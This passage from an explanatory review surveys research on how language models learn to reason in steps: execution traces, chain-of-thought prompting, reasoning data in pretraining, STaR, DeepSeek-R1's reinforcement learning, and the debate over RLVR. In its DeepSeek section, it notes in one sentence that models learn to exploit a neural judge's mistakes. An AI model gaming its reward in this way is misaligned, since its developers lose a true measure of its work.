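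The test also covers only one task, and the abrupt change of format may have overwritten something useful that the models had learned. Nye and colleagues concluded only that the extra information in training was not solely responsible for the gain. They suggested that models might next learn to use a scratchpad through reinforcement learning, without worked examples.

### From thousands of traces to millions

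Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the comparison with far more data. They collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs for them automatically and recorded more than 1.5 million runs. They then fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B either to predict the output directly or to write a trace of up to 8,192 tokens first. On CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, the direct model predicted 49.3% of outputs correctly and the trace model 78.7%, compared with 37.8% before fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the original study, because the direct model also had plenty of training data. The trace model got both the output and the whole trace right in 75.5% of cases, so it seldom reached a right answer through wrong steps.

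They also varied the size of the steps. Python translates each line of code into several simpler instructions, and one model predicted the state after each line while another did so after each instruction. Both saw only the current state. The first predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly and the second 98.8%, but a typical program took about 8 lines or 39 instructions. Their accuracy on whole programs was almost the same, at 73.3% and 73.5%. The formula pⁿ predicts 73% for the line model and about 63% for the instruction model. The instruction model probably did better than predicted because its errors are not independent but cluster in a few difficult programs. Smaller steps did not help here, unlike in Recchia's long division, because the line model already got most steps right.

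Discarding the history lowered scores by a few points on these short functions but let the models follow much longer runs, of up to 14,000 steps. Training a model to skip ahead cut one of these long runs to about 1,500 predictions.

Later in 2025, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, included traces in the main training of Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. The team first trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion that included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The format is close to the one from 2021, except that the model writes only the variables that have changed. The data also include runs of the test suites of real software projects, and 75 million traces that another language model rewrote as ordinary prose.

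To measure the traces' effect, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting outputs on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy at the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output, rose from 45.8% to 51.5%.

The full-sized model still had to write the trace to get most of the benefit. It gave the correct return value 87.7% of the time when it traced the program line by line, but only 58.1% when it answered directly. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 87.3% with a trace and 83.3% with a free chain of thought in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics raised accuracy with the chain of thought to 94.3% and left accuracy with the trace almost unchanged. The chain of thought averaged 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the trace.

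Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained Code World Model to skip ahead when tracing a program. A debugger lets a programmer pause a program, run one line, or skip to the end of a function. They turned Meta's traces into records of debugger sessions, with the actions chosen at random, and trained the model on 50 billion tokens of them. Its accuracy at predicting a function's return value when skipping to the end rose from 58.1% to 77.9%, and to 83.2% when the prompt also named the line that returns the value.

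For short functions, a single pass can therefore compute much of what a written trace would, if training includes enough examples of skipping. This limits what the addition ablation can establish. However, Beck and colleagues did not train a comparison model on jumps alone, so the single-line steps in their data may not have helped. Accuracy still fell as the model skipped a larger share of the states, and fell faster in a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

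### Where the traces go wrong

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) looked for the causes of Code World Model's remaining errors. Some programs run for so long that the trace reaches the token limit before the program ends. This accounted for almost half of the failures on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but few on CruxEval.

Most of the wrong answers on CruxEval involved strings. Rahmani had the model trace programs that apply several functions one after another. With numbers, lists and other non-string data types, it traced all 10 programs of each type correctly at five functions. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% at two functions to 25% at five. The likely cause is the way the model divides text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but in the string "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens, so the model cannot find a match.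 Nye and colleagues had avoided this problem in their sums by putting spaces between the digits.

Long traces also fail because of copying errors. Rahmani gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, usually because the model had miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and the model only had to compute the new values, it was still right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles. If errors are independent, that means fewer than one mistake per thousand updates. Copying was also the main weakness of Recchia's long-division model.

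### Whether tracing helps with anything else

Researchers have also hoped that a model that can predict what code does will write better code, but the first result was discouraging. After training on traces, Nye and colleagues' largest model solved 54% of MBPP's programming tasks with 80 attempts at each, compared with 62% for the original model. In *CWM*'s experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, traces made almost no difference to repairing real software, with 18.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified fixed without them and 18.4% with them. Adding records of an AI agent working on software raised this to 22.1%.

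Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to repair faulty programs, with and without traces in five formats. They concluded that traces were of limited use, partly because models without them had the best score in seven of nine comparisons on writing code, but those models had received no repair training at all. Compared with models trained on the same repair data without traces, the best trace format scored higher in all nine, mostly by small margins. Picking the best of five formats after seeing the results also inflates those margins. Wang and colleagues put the traces in the input, next to the faulty program, so their experiment tests whether models benefit from reading traces more than whether they benefit from learning to write them.

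Rewriting traces as prose has produced somewhat better results. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) start from correct solutions to programming-contest problems. A language model turns each problem into a word problem with no sign of its programming origin. The researchers then run the solution with added commands that record intermediate values, and a language model writes a chain of thought around those values. They also use the values to reward correct steps in reinforcement learning.

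With reinforcement learning, the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 58.9% to 62.7% on general reasoning and from 64.2% to 69.0% on mathematics. The general reasoning average includes the researchers' own test, and without it the gain falls from 3.8 points to about 2.5. Fine-tuning on the original contest problems lowered the model's score on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 76.0% to 43.9%, whereas fine-tuning on the reworded problems left it at 77.0%. Zhang and colleagues think a model that recognises a contest problem tries to recall a standard program for it instead of working through the steps.

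## Derivations in pretraining text

Nye and colleagues trained their models on thousands of traces. OpenAI had trained its 2020 model, GPT-3, only to continue ordinary text, yet by July of that year users were getting it to work through sums step by step. Nobody had fine-tuned it to do this, so the ability must have come from its pretraining text.

### Step-by-step sums in a text adventure

Many of these users reached GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model continues the story a player types, so they could have a character explain the calculation. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the first examples. They include anonymous posts on the message board 4chan, one about conversations with a character called the Wise Wolf Holo, and posts by a user named kleptid on 17 July 2020.

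These were anecdotes, and the players helped the model. In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, a user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The user ran two copies of the model, one to pick the first number and one to keep the running total, and had to retry twice after getting no real answer. One commenter warned about demonstrations in which the human quietly puts much of the solution into the prompt. Another tried the method and got a muddled reply.

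*How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021), from Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, describes a more structured version. Each example in the prompt has a line marked "reason" between its input and output, and the model then writes its own reason before it answers.

### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea systematically. They wrote short solutions to eight school word problems and put both in the prompt before each test question. The comparison prompt gave examples with only the answers. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 18% of GSM8K with the answers-only prompt and 57% with the solutions. The largest GPT-3, fine-tuned on GSM8K, had reached 33%.

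Eight examples are too few to teach a model to solve word problems, so PaLM must already have been able to write out solutions to them. The wording of the examples mattered little, since prompts with solutions written by three different people, and prompts with examples drawn at random from GSM8K, all clearly beat the answers-only prompt.

The method improved scores only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical solutions that lowered their scores, as GPT-2's had on MATH. This threshold is specific to prompting, since Recchia's model learned long division with only 125 million parameters when fine-tuned on steps. Even in large models, steps made little difference or lowered scores on problems that need a single operation.

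Wei and colleagues also varied what the examples contained. Showing only an equation before the answer hardly helped on GSM8K, though it did help on problems with one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the question. Replacing the solution with dots, one for each character of the equation, gave about the same accuracy as showing no steps. Extra tokens alone therefore did not help these models, although nobody had trained them to use dots. Putting the solution after the answer did not help either. This counts against the idea that the examples merely activate relevant knowledge, since that prompt contained the same solutions.

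The steps were usually sound when the answer was right. The researchers read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another large Google model, had reached the correct answer, and found only two that got there by luck. These experiments don't show what in the pretraining text enabled the models to do this, or why steps that add no new information help a text predictor.

### Learning from neighbouring facts

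Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that intermediate steps help because most documents cover only a few closely related things. Suppose someone asks a model about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France typically doesn't. To answer directly, the model has to connect France with the climate of Paris, and the two seldom appear together in its training text. If it writes "Paris" first, it needs only the connections from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate, which both appear often.

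To test this, they generated 100 Bayes nets, each with 100 variables equal to 0 or 1. In each net, they drew 100 random arrows between the variables and gave each variable a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. They kept ten nets in which some distant variables were strongly related, because a model can predict weakly related variables quite well from their overall frequencies alone.

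For each network, they trained transformers of about 33 million parameters on a million samples. A sample is a list such as "X17=0, X52=1, X5=1", with the name of the last variable, the target, also given at the top. They chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables that had no arrow between them, and never put both members of a pair in the same sample. In the test, the transformers had to estimate the probability of one member given the value of the other.

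They compared three kinds of training data:

| Training data | Variables in each sample |
|---|---|
| Local | A central variable and those near it in the network, with a fifth dropped at random |
| Wrongly local | Variables that are near one another in a different, unrelated network |
| Full | Nearly all 100 variables |

They also compared four ways of answering. In the first, the model estimated the target directly. In the second, the experimenters named the variables on the path between the pair, and the model filled in their values. In the third, the model chose its own intermediate variables and stopped when it reached the target. The fourth was a control in which the model filled in the same number of irrelevant variables. For every method except the direct one, they averaged the estimates from ten sampled chains.

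With local data, the model's estimates were much more accurate when it used relevant steps, and nearly as accurate when it chose the steps itself. Irrelevant steps did not help. With full data, choosing its own steps did not substantially improve the model's estimates. With wrongly local data, the model had not learned accurate connections between variables that it could chain together.

The direct estimates were almost perfect for similar pairs that did appear together in the local samples, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. A single pass could therefore represent these relationships. The direct method failed on the other pairs because the model lacked examples of them, not because it had too few layers. This makes locality a fifth explanation of why steps help, alongside serial computation, memory, an easier training signal and rounding.

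Training on local data also took fewer tokens. The researchers trained another model on full samples without keeping any pairs apart, so that it could learn every relationship directly. That model needed about 650 million tokens to reach the accuracy that the local model, when writing its own steps, reached after about 200 million.

With only one or two chains to average, however, the model was less accurate with steps than without, because each chain fixes particular values for the intermediate variables, which may be unlikely. Steps improved accuracy when more than three chains were averaged. A user who asks for a single chain of thought gets no averaging.

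### The proof on three variables

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this result for variables in a chain. In a chain of three variables, each 0 or 1, A influences B and B influences C. The training data contain A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The proof assumes that the model minimises the usual prediction loss plus a penalty that pulls every prediction towards even odds.

For a pair in the data, the best prediction is a compromise between the true probability p and even odds:

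q(B|A) = (1 − λ) p(B|A) + λ/2

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. For A and C, no data counteract it, so the direct prediction is q(C|A) = 1/2.

The model can instead predict B from A, then C from B, and add up the results over both values of B. If λ is the same for both links, this gives:

(1 − λ)² p(C|A) + [1 − (1 − λ)²]/2

The direct prediction is wrong by |p(C|A) − 1/2|. The chained prediction is wrong by the same amount multiplied by 1 − (1 − λ)², which is less than 1, so chaining always has the smaller error. The calculation assumes that even odds about B imply even odds about C.

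Suppose each variable matches the one before it 90% of the time, and λ is 0.1. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The direct prediction is 0.50, an error of 0.32. The model has learned a match probability of 0.86 for each link, so the chained prediction is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, an error of 0.06.

With n links, the factor becomes 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, so the advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer. At λ = 0.1, chaining removes 81% of the error over two links but only 12% over twenty. The errors compound as in the formula pⁿ, although here they are biases in the learned probabilities, not mistakes in individual steps.

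The proof understates how well direct prediction works in practice, because it assumes that the model has no information about C given A. The trained transformers instead based their predictions on how often the target was 1 overall, which is usually a better guess than even odds. The proof applies to any predictor that minimises this loss, whatever its architecture, so the benefit it describes does not depend on extra serial computation.

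### Practice at chaining

The experiment does more to explain why steps help than why a model writes them. Every training sample listed other variables before the target, so a model that imitated its data would write intermediate variables whether or not they helped. GPT-3 was trained on different text, and it tended to answer immediately unless the prompt led it to write steps.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, separate knowledge of facts from practice at chaining them. They invented 32 people and 32 relationships, and trained models on a mixture of single facts and worked chains of two to four facts. Every fact appeared on its own, but the chains used only some of them. Each test question required at least one fact that had not appeared in a training chain. Models trained on mixtures did better than models trained only on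 single facts or only on chains in every setting the paper shows. Models can therefore use a fact in a chain after seeing it only on its own, but they do this better if they have also been trained on chains of other facts.

Longer chains called for more single facts. For a simplified transformer on a related task, Huang and colleagues derive the best share of the training loss to give to single facts as 1/(2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z is the length of the chains times the fraction of facts that appear in them. If chains cover 70% of the facts, the best share is about 54% for two-step chains and 60% for four-step chains.

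### Adding reasoning to ordinary documents

If models learn to use intermediate steps from pretraining text, adding more derivations to that text should make them better at using steps. Minerva's success after further training on technical text fits this idea but doesn't test it, because prompting and sampling also contributed to its scores.

Developers now add such data deliberately. Huang and colleagues note that Olmo 3 received reasoning traces in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, and that Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining included examples in the style of fine-tuning data. A recent model's ability to write intermediate steps before any fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

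Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, had a language model write the thoughts an expert might have about each document, then appended them to the document. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain documents and one on documents with thoughts. The thoughts took up so many tokens that the second model was trained on only about a third as many documents. It still solved 50.1% of GSM8K and 21.8% of MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the plain model.

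The gap remained after the researchers fine-tuned both models on the same 350,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The models scored 82.4% and 33.8% on 500 problems from MATH, and 35.2% and 1.0% on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so longer training cannot explain the difference.

In another experiment, both models were limited to 10 billion tokens of documents and trained for 40 billion tokens. The plain model went through its documents four times and levelled off, while the model trained with added thoughts kept improving, so adding thoughts about the documents helped more than repeating them.

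Wang and colleagues suggest that some tokens, such as the answer to a hard problem, are too difficult to learn in one prediction, and that the thoughts break them into easier steps. But the thoughts come after the document, so the model cannot use them to predict the answer where it first appears. The model more likely benefits from learning to write the thoughts, where the answer appears again after some intermediate steps.

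They also trained existing models further. Llama 3.2 3B scored 18.6% on the 2024 AIME after training on 100 billion tokens of documents with thoughts and then fine-tuning, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning alone. This comparison is weaker because the model that was only fine-tuned received no extra documents of any kind. Qwen2.5-7B gained less, rising from 50.5% to 57.5%, probably because its original pretraining had already included more reasoning.

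### Early or late

None of this settles whether reasoning data has to come early. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, argue that it does. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. The models combine attention with Mamba layers, a recurrent design. The baseline saw only general text, mathematics and code, while for the others reasoning data in question-and-answer form made up 20% of the mixture. The researchers then fine-tuned all of them on the same small set of high-quality solutions:

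| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 34.0% |
| Small, high-quality set | 37.3% |
| Large, varied set | 46.7% |
| Both sets | 51.0% |

Akter and colleagues give 26.6% for the first row in their own version of this comparison, but that figure appears to be an average over several fine-tuning sets. The 29.9% comes from the same fine-tuning set as the last three rows.

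They then trained the first and last of these models further with reinforcement learning, and the averages became 37.9% and 56.7%. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 12.3% and 45.2%. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining.

The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the experiment changed both the timing and the amount of reasoning data. The models pretrained with reasoning data had seen about 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning began. To see whether the baseline could catch up, the researchers doubled its fine-tuning data, which brought it within about 3 points of the weakest of those models. They did not test a larger increase. The results therefore show only that a large amount of reasoning data in pretraining helps more than a modest addition later.

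The baseline also fell further behind during the later training. On two tests of general knowledge, it was 7 points behind the best-prepared model after pretraining and 26 points behind after reinforcement learning. Some of that gap may come from its unfamiliarity with the question-and-answer format, not from weaker reasoning.

Huang and colleagues changed only the timing. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on mathematical web pages and worked solutions, with the solutions always making up 20% of the total, and varied when the solutions first appeared. They measured perplexity on GSM8K's solutions, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

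| Solutions introduced after | Share of solutions from then on | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10,000 steps | 20% | 5.7 |
| 4,000 steps | 33% | 5.9 |
| 6,000 steps | 50% | 6.4 |
| 8,000 steps | 100% | 11.1 |

Starting early worked best, but a delay of 4,000 steps made little difference. The model did much worse when the last fifth of training contained only solutions, so the cause may be the abrupt change in data as much as the late start. The model was also tiny, and the researchers did not fine-tune it afterwards or measure how many problems it solved.

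Too much reasoning data was also harmful. In a separate run on 10 billion tokens, perplexity was lowest when solutions made up 20% of the data. With solutions alone, the model trained on the same 277 million tokens about 36 times, and perplexity rose above 1,800. Repetition may also explain why the small, high-quality set helped Akter and colleagues' models less than the large one did. The small set has 1.2 million examples, which would have to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition.

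### The model that wrote the traces

In most of this work, a stronger model wrote the reasoning data. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, to write the thoughts for their pretraining data. Their new model could learn facts, methods and clear mathematical prose from these thoughts, as well as the habit of working in steps. They point out that it nearly matched Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 150 times as many tokens, but this comparison doesn't count the data used to train Qwen3-8B. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also relies on a teacher model, which inserts thoughts between the passages of a text.

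A fairer baseline would use text of the same length by the same teacher, but without intermediate steps. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Akter and colleagues report such a comparison. Akter and colleagues also did not train a model on the same questions with only the answers, so their gains may come partly from the choice of problems.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a stronger teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B on thoughts from one of two teachers, then fine-tuned it. It scored 17.7% on the 2024 AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and 11.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one. But both teachers had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so even the smaller one could pass on what it had learned.

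Traces written by a program avoid this problem. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, trained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of puzzles with automatically generated solutions. In the usual order, the solutions came after the general text and before reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, accuracy was higher when they mixed the solutions into the end of pretraining and kept them in the data during reinforcement learning. Because they made both changes at once, this comparison does not isolate the benefit of starting earlier.

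A program also generated most of the traces for Code World Model. Training on them made the model better at predicting program outputs but not at repairing real software. When the steps did not include prose from a stronger model, training on them improved the skill they demonstrated but little else.

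## Learning steps from the model's own solutions and from rewards

Paid workers, Python interpreters or stronger models produced the steps in all the training data described so far. People are slow and expensive, and a program can produce steps only for tasks that someone already knows how to program. Answers are much easier to collect than steps, and the reinforcement learning that Nye and colleagues suggested in 2021 needs only answers. They proposed rewarding each right answer, with a smaller reward for a longer scratchpad. The best-known later methods reward right answers but do not penalise length.

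### Keeping the solutions that work

An early version came from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of problems with answers, and a handful of worked examples. Their method repeats a loop:

1. The model sees the worked examples and writes a solution to every training problem.
2. The researchers keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
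3. For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a new solution. If this one ends correctly, the researchers keep it and delete the hint.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to the first step, until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the model learns nothing from problems it fails, so progress ends when it stops solving new ones.

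GPT-J was trained to add numbers of up to five digits using Nye and colleagues' scratchpad format. At first it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but one round of training raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of all the sums, compared with 76.3% for a model fine-tuned on answers alone. Without hints, it learned in stages and could hardly add numbers of a given length until it had mastered numbers one digit shorter.

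Zelikman and colleagues also tried GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations with five options each:

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The 72.5% score almost matched that of a GPT-3 model that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers. On GSM8K, the model's own solutions were a poor substitute for human ones. Cobbe and colleagues had reached 20.6% by training a model of the same size on human-written solutions, although they used GPT-3 with a calculator.

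The method checks only the answer, so solutions with bad reasoning enter the training data. Guessing gets 20% of CommonsenseQA questions right, and simple word association gets about 30%. Some of the model's solutions just asserted that the question implied the answer. When the researchers sampled more varied solutions instead of giving hints, the model reached more right answers through wrong steps, and on addition its scratchpads gradually became nonsense and it stopped improving. The method also needs a model that can already solve some problems, and GPT-2 could not get started, even on addition.

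### Rewarding the answer

STaR approximates reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the average reward for its outputs. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard update raises the probability of each solution that reaches the right answer and makes no use of the others. Fine-tuning on the solutions STaR keeps does much the same.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The team did not fine-tune the base model on any solutions first. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code on test cases. It gave one reward for correctness and another for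 using the right format. The team avoided using a neural network as the judge because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. If solution i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage was:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. Each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.87, so a rare success gets more weight. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

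The update then maximises the average over the 16 solutions of:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The update raises this ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip function limits ρᵢ to a range around 1, which removes the incentive to move it much further in one update. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Unlike STaR, this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also learns from wrong solutions, by making them less likely. But every step in a solution gets the same advantage, so a bad step still becomes more probable if the solution reaches the right answer despite it.

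R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 updates. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation. But length and accuracy both jumped at update 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so the old limit had evidently been restricting the model's performance.

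R1-Zero had already been exposed to written reasoning in pretraining. Its data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether such answers explained the results, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The improvement therefore didn't require long traces from reasoning models, though it may have required ordinary worked solutions. The team's earlier attempts with general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed because the longer responses were just repetitive. The team attributes this to the models' size, but Qwen2-Math-7B improved with only 7 billion parameters after being trained for mathematics, so pretraining probably matters too.

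R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on readable examples. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's accuracy. This result fits the serial-computation explanation, because separate answers cannot build on one another, but the two models differ in much more than the length of their answers.

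### Fine-tuning small models on long traces

DeepSeek then used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them, a process called distillation. This stage used only teacher forcing, as in 2021, without reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the distilled Qwen models scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates scored only 47.0%.

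The smallest distilled model also solved 83.9% of MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. GPT-2, with the same number of parameters, had scored 5.3% on MATH when it wrote its own solutions. Much better pretraining accounts for part of this gap, but the distilled model also trained on about a hundred times as many solutions, and these were far longer than the few-sentence solutions that Hendrycks and colleagues used. R1's traces also include mistakes that R1 then corrects, so training on them gives a model examples of how to continue after a mistake.

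A small number of examples can also have a large effect. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 59.0%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. As with PaLM and its eight worked examples, the base model must already have had much of the necessary knowledge.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training with outcome rewards, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), also mainly brings out what a base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with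 probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that their trained versions could. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR finds the base model's good solutions more efficiently but adds no new ones, and even loses some.

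More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so they read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models got right. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results followed the same pattern on programming tasks, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Their claim that all of the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model has weaker support, since it rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which they checked on two problems.

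*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites two replies from 2025. Wen, Liu and colleagues found that RLVR encourages correct reasoning when the score takes into account the steps as well as the answer. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that longer, carefully controlled training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

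Later experiments have often reproduced the loss at large k. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That is weak evidence by itself, since on a 30-problem test such as AIME the drop would amount to one problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can eliminate the few successes.

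*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models this mathematically. In it, a model has a fixed set of strategies and picks strategy j with probability wⱼ, whatever the problem. Training multiplies each wⱼ by exp(τfⱼ), where fⱼ is the strategy's average success and τ is the amount of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, every gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved.

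Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems and strategy B always solves only the other 20%. A model that picks each half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and solves nearly everything within ten attempts. If training makes the model pick A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 74%, but pass@10 falls to about 93% because the model now seldom tries B.

Liu concludes that reinforcement cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The set of strategies is fixed, so new ones cannot appear, and the model cannot learn to choose B when a problem calls for it. Liu proves that if each problem has its own probabilities, exact training never lowers the success rate on any problem. Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes.

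The effect also varies greatly between models. Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with ordinary outcome rewards and found that pass@256 fell by 0.5 points on average, but Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost about 15. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) also notes that RLVR works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, and cites studies that stress the importance of mid-training.

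Cai and colleagues then tried to help the models with problems on which every attempt fails, which leaves all the advantages at zero. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The result does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who had found that distillation adds abilities, because a teacher wrote the crucial solutions. The scores are oddly low. One of the five models, a small one distilled from a later version of R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME on its first attempt, whereas DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5%. If the test cut off long answers, part of the gain may come from the models finishing sooner.

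Experiments on combining skills further support the view that rewards can teach something new. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses a game in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with structures they had not seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two other problems. On problems that joined three, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after the same kind of training on single problems. Those scores are averages over eight attempts, so they do not show whether the base model could have found the solutions with many more attempts.

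For long problems, reliability becomes harder to distinguish from ability. By the formula pⁿ, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 200 steps about once in 28,000 attempts. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The second model has learned no new kind of step, but it solves problems the first would almost never solve in the few hundred attempts these studies allow.

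### Why training needs easy problems

The same formula makes long problems hard to learn from, because a model that rarely finishes a chain correctly gets little useful reward. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple task. The input lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points each, then gives a starting point. The model must name the last point of the starting point's chain. It writes points one at a time until it writes the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that is the right end.

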